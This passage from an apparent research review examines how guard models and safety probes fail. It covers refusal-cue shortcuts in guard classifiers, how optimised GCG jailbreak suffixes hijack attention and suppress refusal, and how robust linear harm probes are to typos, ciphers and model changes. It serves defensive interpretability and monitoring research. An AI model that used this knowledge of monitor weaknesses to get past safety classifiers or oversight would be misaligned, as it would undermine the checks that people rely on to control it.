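The method worked less well on GuardReasoner. The failure rate fell from 21.71% to 11.70% for the 1B version and from 15.96% to 8.51% for the 8B version. The 1B version's rate rose slightly, from 5.34% to 5.67%, when cues were at the end of WildGuardTest responses. These guards write their reasoning before the verdict, so their outputs with and without a cue differ in many ways besides the verdict. The researchers instead compared two cues in the same response, one that flipped the verdict and one that didn't.

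That choice may have limited the method. Both versions of the response contain a refusal, so components that react to any refusal would not distinguish them, and the mask might leave those components in place. The cue may also affect the verdict through the written reasoning, because the verdict can draw on the guard's earlier statement that the assistant declined. The study did not test either explanation.

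### Training data and model size

The low failure rates of the two Nemotron guards suggest that better training data can prevent the shortcut. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) say that refusals should be labeled "safe", as in WildGuardMix, but their dataset has a wider variety of safe responses. Of its 17,368 prompt-response pairs, 5,200 contain synthetic replies to harmful requests. Some of these replies refuse directly, while others offer different help, explain the possible consequences or move the conversation to a safer topic.

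Varied training data could weaken the shortcut even if no example contradicts it. When many safe responses contain no stock refusal, a guard has to learn other features to recognise them, and may then give the refusal less weight. The comparison can't confirm this because the guards also differ in their base models and training methods. Training the same model on each dataset would be a fairer test.

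A more direct remedy is to include harmful responses that contain a refusal. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) explains why adding more harmful responses may not help. A classifier can learn from the other class's examples that a feature is misleading only if the feature occurs in them. Adding ten thousand harmful responses without refusals to WildGuardMix would still leave it with no harmful responses that contain one. GR-Train has 114 harmful responses with refusals, but these were not enough to prevent GuardReasoner's failures, which is unsurprising because they make up only 0.58% of the dataset's refusals.

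Smaller classifiers also seem to fail more often than larger ones in the same family. Averaged over both test sets and all three cue positions, the smaller version's failure rate was 6.27 points higher for GuardReasoner, 7.46 for Llama Guard 3 and 7.00 for Qwen3Guard. Differences between families can be much larger. WildGuard has more than ten times as many parameters as Qwen3Guard 0.6B, but it failed about four times as often when cues were at the start of WildGuardTest responses.

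Other studies give mixed evidence on model size. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired responses from different models, the smaller judge was more sensitive to an apology in four of five model families. When the responses were nearly identical, there was no clear pattern. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) examined misleading correlations in a different task, where models should say "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar people. Stronger correlations in the training data made the models worse at this, and larger models did no better. A larger guard trained on WildGuardMix may also still learn the refusal-cue shortcut, because none of the refusals in its training data would be labeled "harmful".

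## How optimised triggers change a network's internal signals

The refusal cues in the previous section are ordinary sentences, so researchers could guess which features they exploit. Optimised suffixes, such as those GCG produces, are usually unreadable, so researchers can rarely make such guesses. To learn why a suffix works, they have to trace its effects through the network.

The suffix may activate a feature that the classifier normally uses to recognise harmless text. The trigger would then show something about how the classifier judges ordinary inputs. Alternatively, in attention hijacking, the suffix supplies most of the information that reaches the readout position, leaving little from the request. That would point to a weakness in how the network combines information, but would not necessarily show which features it uses.

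### Blocking the path from the suffix

Ben-Tov and colleagues made the most detailed case for hijacking in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025). They wanted to explain why some GCG suffixes work on many harmful requests that weren't used in the search, while others work on only a few.

Ben-Tov and colleagues began with attention knockout, which blocks attention from carrying information directly from one set of token positions to another. If a suffix makes a model comply with a harmful request, but the model refuses when the direct path from the suffix to the template tokens is blocked, the attack depended on that path. They found that the attack works mainly through the information that passes from the suffix to the template tokens just before the answer begins.

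Knockout tests whether a connection is necessary, so the researchers used activation patching to test whether it is also sufficient. They copied activations at the template tokens from a run in which the attack worked into a run in which it failed. The results also suggested that the attack takes effect at the template tokens.

Knockout blocks a head's attention to the suffix, but it usually also raises the head's weights on everything else, because attention weights add up to one. If the model refuses again, the cause might be the loss of the suffix, the added weight on the request, or both.

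### The suffix's share of the signal

Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how much of the signal at the template tokens comes from the suffix. Each token's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight multiplied by the content that the head copies from it. Adding up the contributions of all heads gives the layer's attention output $y$, and grouping them by origin gives a part $y_S$ for each stretch of text $S$. The dominance score of a stretch can be written as

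$$D_S = \frac{y_S \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}, \qquad y = \sum_S y_S .$$

Because the parts add up to $y$, the scores of all the stretches add up to 1.

For example, suppose the output has two dimensions. The suffix contributes $(3, 1)$, the request $(0, 1)$ and the template $(1, 0)$, so $y = (4, 2)$ and $\lVert y \rVert^2 = 20$. The suffix's score is $(3 \times 4 + 1 \times 2)/20 = 0.7$, the request's is 0.1 and the template's is 0.2. A contribution that points against the total gets a negative score, and the other scores then add up to more than 1.

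The score can differ a lot from the attention weight. For example, the request might receive half of the weight and still score only 0.1 if the content the heads copy from it is small or points in another direction.

GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as the other suffix types compared. More universal suffixes also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 at layer 20. This supports the hijacking account, but the correlation explains only about 30% of the variation, so suffixes with similar scores can still differ greatly in how many requests they work on.

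To test the mechanism, the researchers also turned down the largest 1% of contributions. This reduced the attack's success rate on Gemma2, an open Google model, from 60% to 9%, while the model's scores on ordinary tasks fell by only about one to two points. The attack therefore seems to depend on these contributions much more than ordinary answers do.

This experiment doesn't show whether the suffix crowds out the request or adds its own signal favouring compliance, because turning down the suffix's contributions would restore refusal in either case. Replacing those contributions with equally large ones from unrelated text could separate the two explanations. If the model still complied, crowding out would be enough to explain the attack.

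A jailbroken model answers the particular request it received, so information about the request must still reach the output even when a suffix hijacks the model. The suffix can at most keep that information from affecting the decision to refuse. A guard model, however, only has to output a label, and it could do so with almost no information about the request.

### Attention sinks and the refusal direction

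Arditi and colleagues had earlier tested how suffixes affect the refusal direction. They ran a small Qwen model on 128 harmful instructions, each unchanged, with an optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The optimised suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless instructions, while the random suffixes did not. According to the summary of this work in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), a later study of refusal, the optimised suffix also redirected attention in heads that contribute to the refusal direction.

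Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix on one small model, but their control shows that the length of the added text wasn't the cause. In Mohammad and Bayazıt's padding test, ordinary harmless text only slightly weakened a harm detector, which also suggests that length wasn't the cause.

Attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention than their meaning warrants, may explain how a few tokens can have such a large effect. Gu, Pang and colleagues found that language models that generate text one token at a time attend heavily to the first token even when it carries little meaning. They found this with many kinds of input, and in small models too. Punctuation and template tokens can also become sinks.

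According to *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, tokens in optimised suffixes also tend to become attention sinks. Weakening the influence of these sinks reduced attack success by up to 84%, and the pattern held across several models and methods of producing suffixes.

The study found that suffix sinks take attention weight away from the request and also add small changes along the line of the refusal direction. These changes build up from layer to layer until they suppress that direction. Crowding out, in which the suffix only takes weight away from the request, therefore seems to be an incomplete explanation.

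*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) separates the same two effects in its analysis of a defence that corrects a model's activations at one layer. Correcting only the last position does not generally stop an attack, because the next layer brings in more of the suffix's signal from the uncorrected positions. The paper proves that correcting every suffix position limits both the content that attention carries and the suffix's effect on the attention weights.

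### Early neurons in encoder classifiers

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines how GCG suffixes fool four safety classifiers from the BERT family and places the start of the process elsewhere. These classifiers are encoders, which produce a label or a representation of a text instead of continuing it. Each position in an encoder can take in information from the whole text, including what comes later, so a suffix can change the activations at the request's own tokens. This is impossible in a chat model.

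The researchers used activation patching and attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effect of a patch without running it. They found the same two stages in all four classifiers. In the early layers, MLP neurons at the suffix positions build up the adversarial signal. Attention then carries that signal to positions outside the suffix. This second stage depends on the suffix positions' keys, the vectors that determine how much attention other positions give them.

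The study also found that separate GCG searches converged on the same small, interpretable set of neurons. This is the best evidence so far that optimised suffixes exploit particular features. If a suffix only had to produce a signal strong enough to overwhelm the request's, different searches would be less likely to converge on the same neurons. The study describes the features these neurons respond to as non-robust, the kind that Ilyas and colleagues found in images.

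They also wrote readable text based on what the neurons respond to, and its effect carried over to much larger NemoGuard monitors. A weakness specific to one network's weights would be less likely to carry over, because separately trained classifiers have different weights, though their training data may contain the same patterns.

The convergence could also arise because GCG uses gradients to choose tokens, which may lead it to keep finding the neurons that are easiest to influence, whether or not they matter for ordinary verdicts. Switching off those neurons and measuring accuracy on ordinary harmful and harmless text would show whether the classifiers normally rely on them.

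This account is compatible with the hijacking account, because attention is necessary in both. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not settle what role the MLP steps play, so chat models might have a similar early stage. One difference that could matter is that the encoders only classify, while a chat model has to decide whether to refuse and then use the same request to write an answer.

### Attention heads in toxicity classifiers and Llama Guard 2

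Researchers can also test whether attacks exploit normal features by comparing the parts of a network that an attack relies on with those that ordinary verdicts rely on. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) did this for attention heads in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*. They trained two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, to detect toxic text in two datasets: Jigsaw, which contains Wikipedia comments written by people, and ToxiGen, which contains machine-written statements about minority groups. They also examined Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter guard model.

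Their attack replaces words in a text with close substitutes chosen for that text, so it isn't a universal trigger, but it can still show which components an attacker can exploit. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero, first on ordinary texts and then on texts where the attack had succeeded.

| Classifier and dataset | Head most needed for ordinary text | Accuracy lost without it | Head most involved in the attack | Accuracy regained without it |
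|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | Layer 9, head 5 | 5.0 points | Layer 9, head 5 | 50.5 points |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | Layer 6, head 1 | 11.6 points | Layer 6, head 1 | 70.4 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | Layer 11, head 2 | 0.6 points | Layer 9, head 5 | 23.6 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | Layer 4, head 1 | 0.5 points | Layer 6, head 1 | 23.5 points |
| Llama Guard 2, ToxiGen | Layer 13, head 18 | 4.0 points | Layer 1, head 29 | 37.3 points |

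On Jigsaw, the same head mattered most for both ordinary comments and the attack. In these two classifiers, the attack seems to work through a feature they normally use.

The large gains on Jigsaw, however, are less impressive than they look. The attack started from 7,400 comments, of which only 583 were toxic, and it succeeded on 5,026 of them against BERT. At least 4,443 of those successes, or 88%, must have been harmless comments that the attack made BERT label toxic. For RoBERTa the share was at least 76%. A classifier that labelled everything harmless would have got all of these comments right. If the head detects toxicity, switching it off pushes the classifier towards labelling everything harmless, so much of the "recovered" accuracy may come from no longer detecting toxicity.

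Furniturewala and Zubiaga's own check supports this reading. Switching off the two heads most involved in the attack on RoBERTa lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by 1.67 points when 10% of the comments were toxic and by 36.88 points when 90% were. The researchers likewise conclude that the heads are selective detectors of toxicity. The experiment therefore shows more about how an attack can set off a toxicity detector than about how toxic text gets past one.

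In Llama Guard 2, by contrast, the ten heads most needed for ordinary text were in layers 7 to 14. None of them was among the ten most involved in the attack, which were concentrated in the first two layers. An attack on this guard may therefore work through heads that the guard hardly needs to classify ordinary text. But substituted words enter the network at its first layers, so blocking an early head could undo their effect whichever later feature they influence. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also did not measure how removing the heads involved in the attack affects Llama Guard 2's accuracy on ordinary text.

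They suggest that the vulnerable heads move closer to the input as models grow. Three models are too few to establish this, especially since BERT and RoBERTa are nearly the same size, yet their most vulnerable heads are three layers apart.

### Disturbances that grow across a guard's layers

*Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) also traced attacks on Llama Guard to the start of the network. GCG lowered Llama Guard 3's accuracy from 100% to between 12% and 25%, depending on the dataset. The perfect starting score means little because the labels depended partly on Llama Guard 3's own verdicts, but the drop is still very large.

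Lv and colleagues plotted the activations of original and attacked texts at different depths. The two groups were already apart in the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, and were further apart at the end of the network. They also converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". These probabilities were indistinguishable for original and attacked texts up to layer 27 and diverged only in the last five layers. They conclude that a small disturbance in the embeddings grows as it passes through the network and changes the classification.

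The first part of this evidence is weak, since any change to the words of a text changes its embeddings. The second part is ambiguous, because a middle layer may hold information that determines the verdict in a form the output step can't yet use. The probabilities could then agree up to layer 27 even if the attack changed that information much earlier.

Their proposed repair is a more useful test. It adds small trained modules that correct the embeddings and adjust attention in later layers. On one dataset, Llama Guard 3's accuracy under GCG was 18% without the repair, 72% with only the embeddings corrected, and 94% with attention in every fifth layer adjusted as well. Correcting the embeddings evidently helps a lot, but it doesn't remove the whole effect.

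The training data for these modules included attacked texts from the same three datasets used for testing. The modules may partly have learned to recognise attacks and change the verdict without restoring the signal that the original text would have produced. The repaired guard also misclassified 8% of the unmodified texts.

### What attention patterns can explain

Lv and colleagues also compared attention maps, which show how much weight each position receives. On the original texts, the guard gave high weight to key words. On attacked texts, the weights were more spread out, and the researchers infer that the guard lost the cues it needed. This differs from hijacking, in which a few suffix tokens dominate the attention, although the words that matter receive less weight in both cases.

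Attention maps alone are poor evidence for either account. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tested two assumptions behind using them as evidence, that a position still represents the same word in deeper layers and that attention weights show which information the network uses. When they shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, the maps still looked linguistically meaningful. They also found that by the middle layers, the activations at a position had moved well away from the original word's embedding and combined information from several positions.

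A low similarity to the original embedding doesn't prove that information about the word is lost, because the network may have stored it in a different form. But the mixing makes it hard to read an attention map word by word, because a head that gives high weight to "weapon" in layer 20 may be taking in information from elsewhere in the sentence.

Ben-Tov and colleagues avoid much of this problem because they measured contributions instead of weights alone and changed the network to test their explanation. The mixing still affects how to interpret their scores, because the suffix comes after the request and its positions can take in information about the request and pass it on. A dominance score of 0.7 for the suffix in a late layer means that 70% of the signal comes through the suffix's positions, but some of that signal may be about the request.

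Researchers could test this by preventing the suffix's positions from receiving information from the request. If the attack still worked and the score stayed high, the suffix's own tokens would account for the effect. If the attack failed and the score dropped, the suffix would have been transforming information about the request, and "crowding out" would be misleading.

### Whether the harm signal survives

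If models represent harm separately from refusal, a detectable harm signal should remain even when a trigger suppresses refusal. Yin, Han and Li (2026) argue in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* that it does. They worked backwards from the refusal direction in a middle layer of two Llama models to measure how much each attention head contributes to it. They then compared the heads' contributions on harmless instructions, harmful instructions that the model refused, and the same harmful instructions with a successful attack.

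To decide whether a head responds differently to two kinds of input, they used the overlap between its two distributions of scores,

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x), p_2(x)\big)\,dx,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the distributions. The overlap is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The researchers first selected heads with an overlap below 0.5 between harmful and harmless inputs, and then looked for those whose scores an attack changed.

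Attacks suppressed some attention heads, mainly in the early layers. Other heads, mainly in the middle layers, contributed more to the refusal direction under attack than on the plain harmful request. Intervening on eight of the early heads, with no attack in the prompt, raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0% to over 95%. Suppressing a few heads is therefore enough to prevent refusal, but Yin and colleagues note that real attacks may also work in other ways.

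The persistence of the middle-layer signal is harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues call it a harmful feature, but they measured it along the refusal direction and did not analyse Zhao and colleagues' separate harmfulness direction. The result also seems to conflict with Arditi and colleagues' finding that a suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction to the level of harmless instructions. The difference may come from the models or from the attacks, since Yin and colleagues combined GCG with several kinds of readable jailbreak. Their sample was also unusual because they kept only the attack prompts that turned a refusal into compliance, which left 378 of about 10,000 for one model and 176 for the other.

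The finding that the middle-layer heads stay active is also partly circular, because heads were placed in this group if their scores rose under attack. When Yin and colleagues traced the scores back to individual tokens, these heads responded even more strongly to the text of the attack than to the request. They may therefore detect that a prompt looks like a jailbreak. That would be useful for a monitor, but it wouldn't show that the model still represents the request as harmful.

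In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) measured how far GCG suffixes moved a model's activations along each of 1,036 concept vectors. To make each vector, they had a language model write pairs of stories that differed in one respect, such as whether an agent pursued its goal honestly or exploited the way it was rewarded. They then took the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of story. They measured the suffixes' effect at the last token before the answer.

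The largest shifts were towards concepts such as generating harmful content, pursuing proxy objectives and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher, which makes sense because the trigger is a string of unreadable tokens. So even before the model writes anything, its activations under attack differ in some respects from those for an ordinary harmless prompt, which is consistent with the idea that information about harm survives the attack.

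However, the vectors don't isolate harm, because each one contrasts a concept with its opposite. A suffix that only suppressed refusal would also cause a shift along a vector that contrasts producing harmful content with declining to produce it. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a large shift along one vector may come from a nearby or correlated direction. They also reported only the few largest shifts out of more than a thousand, and among that many it is easy to find some that fit a plausible explanation.

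Steering provides better evidence that these shifts matter. The researchers pushed the activations against the dangerous directions and scored how harmful the answers were. The average score fell from 0.527 to 0.079 on Qwen3-8B and from 0.340 to 0.201 on Llama-3.1-8B. Steering in random directions at the same strength lowered the scores only to 0.377 and 0.332. On Qwen3-8B, about a third of the reduction could therefore come from disturbing the activations in any direction, but the rest depends on the chosen directions. The models did not refuse harmless requests more often when steered.

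Sparse autoencoders allow a more direct comparison for some attacks. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, 2026) compared the features at the tokens of a harmful request when it stood alone and when it appeared inside a handwritten jailbreak. The request was worded the same way both times, so any change in its features came from the surrounding text. Some features shifted consistently, and moving them back towards their usual values made four models comply less often.

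This shows that context can change how a model represents a harmful request, which is evidence against a fixed harm signal. But the features that shifted may not necessarily represent harm. Stronger steering also made the models worse at following ordinary instructions, so some of the features may be involved in this more general ability. Effective steering often needed tens to hundreds of features, which suggests that the jailbreaks didn't work by changing a single feature.

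Assogba and colleagues found their features with jailbreaks that surround the request, so the comparison can't show what happens under an optimised suffix. A suffix alone can't change the activations at the request's own tokens, so the method would find no differences. Any loss of the harm signal would have to occur at the suffix or the template tokens.

Researchers also disagree about whether different attacks have a common mechanism. The features that Assogba and colleagues found with five handwritten jailbreaks also helped against jailbreaks that reword the request, including PAIR. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* trained probes on 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 methods to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes were accurate on familiar methods but transferred poorly to new ones. It concludes that no universal or linear set of prompt features explains jailbreaks.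 The two results could both be true, since a correction can work against many attacks even if each has its own recognisable pattern.

Because of this variety, *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) explains one successful jailbreak at a time. Its method searches for the smallest set of interpretable changes to the activations that makes the model refuse again. On Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models, it needed six changes on average, while earlier methods often failed even after 20. A universal suffix would be a good test case, because the method could show whether the suffix works through one mechanism or through different mechanisms for different requests. If the same few changes restored refusal for every request that the suffix works on, they would identify a common mechanism.

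## Whether probes read more than the text shows

Researchers usually use a probe or a direction in the activations to measure whether a harm signal survives a trigger. If the measurement mostly detects alarming words, a surviving signal shows only that those words are still in the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that word counts could separate the datasets they had trained their probes on. A harder test is whether a probe still outperforms word counts when the vocabulary no longer reveals the label.

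Activations contain nothing about a request that the text lacks, because the model computes them from the text. The network adds a way of combining words. "Help the victim hide from the stalker" and "help the stalker hide from the victim" contain the same words, so a classifier that counts words gives them the same score. A network that represents who is hiding from whom can produce different activations for the two requests, and a probe can then tell them apart.

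### Held-out question types

Marios Tsatsos compared probes with text-only classifiers on XSTest in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (October 2026). The probes ran on four base models, which are trained only to predict text. Each probe was a logistic regression on one layer's activations, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt.

Tsatsos merged XSTest's question types into eight groups, keeping each safe type with the unsafe type that shares its alarming words, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, rotating through all of them.

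The text-only classifiers used the same kind of regression as the probes, on the same groups. Single words gave an AUC of 0.679, and adding pairs of adjacent words gave 0.680. The best text-only classifier used sequences of three to five characters and reached 0.728, while prompt length gave 0.508, which is close to chance. The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 and beat the character classifier on every group in every model.

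Tsatsos then trained each classifier on all of XSTest and tested it on prompts by other authors: 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench, 1,319 harmless ones from its hard subset, and 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The OR-Bench column below compares the toxic prompts with the hard harmless ones. The last three columns show how many prompts each probe flagged at its default threshold.

| Classifier | AUC, XSTest | AUC, OR-Bench | Toxic flagged | Hard harmless flagged | Ordinary flagged |
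|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 0% |
| Characters only | 0.728 | 0.640 | | | |

The probes' advantage was 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest but only 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench, and for Llama the uncertainty intervals of the two classifiers overlapped. The difficulty came from harmless prompts that sound harmful rather than from the toxic prompts, since every probe reached at least 0.944 when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions.

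Thresholds carried over badly too. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

The OR-Bench result is less damaging than it looks. Cui and colleagues built the hard subset from prompts that models refused, so it may include some harmful prompts that the judges mislabelled. And if a model represents one of these prompts as harmful, an accurate probe of that representation should flag it. The flags show that the probes make mistakes on alarming but harmless prompts, but not whether particular words cause those mistakes.

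The XSTest result has the opposite weakness, because some of the probe's advantage over the character classifier may come from information about word meanings. The classifier was trained from scratch on fewer than 450 prompts, so it could not recognize that two different words mean the same thing. The probe used a network that had already learned this from a huge amount of text.

Li and colleagues found that probes did much better than word counts on a source that neither classifier had been trained on, with AUCs of 0.873 to 0.886 against 0.607. Their audit also shows how other cues get into such tests. In one set of their older prompts, item numbers correlated with the label. In another test, response length alone gave an AUC of 0.995 on Llama.

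### Why a probe survives a rotation

Tsatsos also applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on data curated with its larger model R1. The safety direction, which is the difference between the means for unsafe and safe prompts, had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors. Yet the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

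Part of the explanation is geometric. Only movement along a probe's weights $w$ can change its score. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two equally round clouds, and the line between their centres rotates by an angle $\theta$ away from $w$. The probe then keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them, which is 87% at 30 degrees. If the scores follow normal distributions, the separation $d$, measured in standard deviations, gives

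$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a separation of about 2.09. Keeping 87% of that leaves 1.82, and the AUC falls only to 0.90.

On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, 6 to 16 points more than the angles predict. Some of the rotation may lie in directions that don't affect the probe's output, although Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory because it comes from four models. Directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the change was not specific to safety.

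When a probe transfers to a new release of a model, an auditor doesn't have to retrain it, but the transfer is little evidence of what the probe responds to. The new release receives the same words, so a probe that detects alarming words could transfer just as well.

### Pairs on the same topic

XSTest pairs share an alarming word but often differ in topic, as with killing a process and killing a person. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used pairs that have the same topic and a similar form but ask for different things. For example, one security request might be about adapting a malicious program for unauthorised use, and the other about analysing the same program during an authorised investigation. Language models generated the candidate pairs, Schwarz reviewed 450 by hand, and the main test used 70 of those.

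Schwarz built a difference-of-means probe for each of five models from 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions. The probes separated new AdvBench requests from XSTest's safe questions with AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999, but their AUCs on the 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests were 0.701 to 0.860. With thresholds set to catch about 95% of harmful requests, the probes caught at least 94% of those in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of their harmless partners (69 of 70 for Llama). At the same thresholds, they flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe questions, so a low false-alarm rate on XSTest doesn't guarantee a low rate for legitimate work on a dangerous topic.

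The text-only classifiers, trained on the same 200 prompts, did worse. Their scores fell from 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test to 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, close to chance. Evidently, the activations contained a distinction that carried over to the pairs and that word and character counts did not capture.

The results were different when Schwarz trained the classifiers on some of the pairs and tested them on others. Probes on three models scored 0.980 to 0.995, but a classifier using only word counts scored 0.955. In a separate comparison, activations did slightly worse than text-only classifiers for all three models, with intervals that included zero. The pairs shared a topic but differed in some words, and with suitable training those differences were nearly enough to solve the task.

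Another of Schwarz's results is more favourable to probes. Two further methods used a separate collection of about 3,000 harmful and harmless requests in 43 categories and accounted for other variation in the activations. Without training on any of the pairs, they reached AUCs of 0.943 to 0.974 on the main 70 pairs. The text-only classifiers had trained on either the 200 broad prompts or the pairs themselves, so their scores don't show how well a text-only classifier would have done with the larger collection.

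### Ordinary typos

A probe that measured only harm should hardly react to a typo. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the user's message. They then made an average of 3.3 small edits to each test prompt, such as a mistyped letter, a stray capital or a changed final punctuation mark.

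The share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a classifier can keep a high AUC while missing many more prompts at a strict threshold. In a separate check on 594 pairs of responses, a language model judged that the edits and a much heavier form of mistyping, taken together, left the perceived request unchanged 94.6% of the time.

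Position explains the probe's losses better than keywords do. The researchers didn't aim the edits at harmful words, and the probe read a single position just after the edits, where the disturbance was still large. In three models, a typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the disturbance fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. A small neural network reading the same position as the probe lost just as much. Probes that combined activations from the whole message lost at most half a point, but they lost 3.8 to 16.8 points when every second word contained a typo.

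David and colleagues repaired the single-position probe by inserting about 30 tokens of fixed text between the message and the readout. The software discards this text before the model answers. Once retrained at the new position, the probe lost only 0.6 points to the same edits. Training on mistyped prompts left a loss of 3.7 points.

These figures come from prompts that resemble the training data. When the researchers left out one dataset at a time, the original probe caught an average of 38.9% of malicious prompts at the same false-alarm rate, before any typos. The inserted text raised this to 47.2%, but typos then lowered it by 4.5 points instead of 3.5. Changing the dataset therefore affected detection far more than the typos did. The experiment shows that a single-position probe's score depends partly on details other than harm or vocabulary, but it doesn't show whether the same edits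 would have affected a text-only classifier less.

### An instruction before the readout

*Latent Undertow* used neutral text before the readout, and *Prompted to Discriminate* tests whether the wording of that text matters. A fixed instruction is the same for every prompt, so it gives a text-only classifier no new information. Any improvement has to come from how the model processes the request after receiving the instruction, or from the new readout position.

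The researchers used 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts. The table shows the average change in AUC, in points, on benchmarks left out of training, compared with adding nothing.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| A request to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
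| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

On Gemma, asking about length helped almost as much as asking about malice, so the gain in ranking can't depend on the model judging harm. Without added text, Gemma's directions from benign to malicious prompts had little in common across datasets, with an average cosine of 0.18. Adding any text brought them closer, and a direction from the other datasets then separated benign from malicious prompts in a new dataset with an AUC of about 0.93 instead of 0.74. On Llama and Qwen, the directions transferred well without added text.

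Naming the classes mattered more at a strict threshold. With "malicious" and "benign", the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by 19.6 points on Llama and 24.2 on Gemma. With "A" and "B", it fell by 8.4 points on Llama and rose by 17.6 on Gemma. This suggests that the model's existing representation of malice can improve detection, but results at such a low false-alarm rate are noisy, and on Qwen the wording made almost no difference. The averages also conceal large changes on individual benchmarks. On Llama, for example, the request to read carefully lowered the AUC on one benchmark from 83 to 63.

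### Evidence from a whole passage

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, from April 2026, researchers tried to reduce the false alarms that a few technical terms cause in streaming probes. Their method averages the probe's token scores over windows of 16 tokens, and then averages the eight highest windows:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}, \qquad z = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \in T_8} \bar z_t,$$

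where $z_t$ is the score at token $t$ and $T_8$ contains the end positions of the eight highest windows. An earlier method gave windows more weight the higher they scored, so one of them could decide the result. The new method also adds a penalty during training when scores vary too much across the suspicious parts of a harmless conversation.

The eight-window rule alone doesn't require evidence from separate parts of the passage, because the windows overlap. A token that scores 32 points above its neighbours raises the score of each of the 16 windows that contain it by two points, and those windows can fill all eight places. The penalty does more to discourage isolated spikes.

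On biology conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC rose from 97.4% with the earlier method to 98.2%. The researchers report a 35.55% gain in the share of harmful conversations caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. The area under the curve for false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, rose from 65.4% to 78.8% with the eight-window rule and to 82.2% with the penalty as well.

A more specific test used 448 harmless prompts that placed sensitive biology terms in settings such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. All the probes and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these prompts. But the new method's lead over the earlier one grew from 0.8 to 1.5 AUC points on Llama and from 0.7 to 2.7 on Qwen3, as one would expect if the new method relied less on single terms. It still failed on long expert discussions full of such terms and on conversations about a game in which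 players spread a disease, because requiring more evidence doesn't help when misleading words appear throughout the text.

### When the original words disappear

The same researchers fine-tuned Llama to understand five ciphers that left none of the original words visible. Before this fine-tuning, probes trained on plain text scored AUCs of 57% to 67% on enciphered conversations. Afterwards, the same probes scored 96% to 99% without retraining. Because the original words weren't in the text, the probes must have used something the model had recovered. That could still have been the words themselves, since a model that deciphers a sensitive term may represent it much as it would in plain text.

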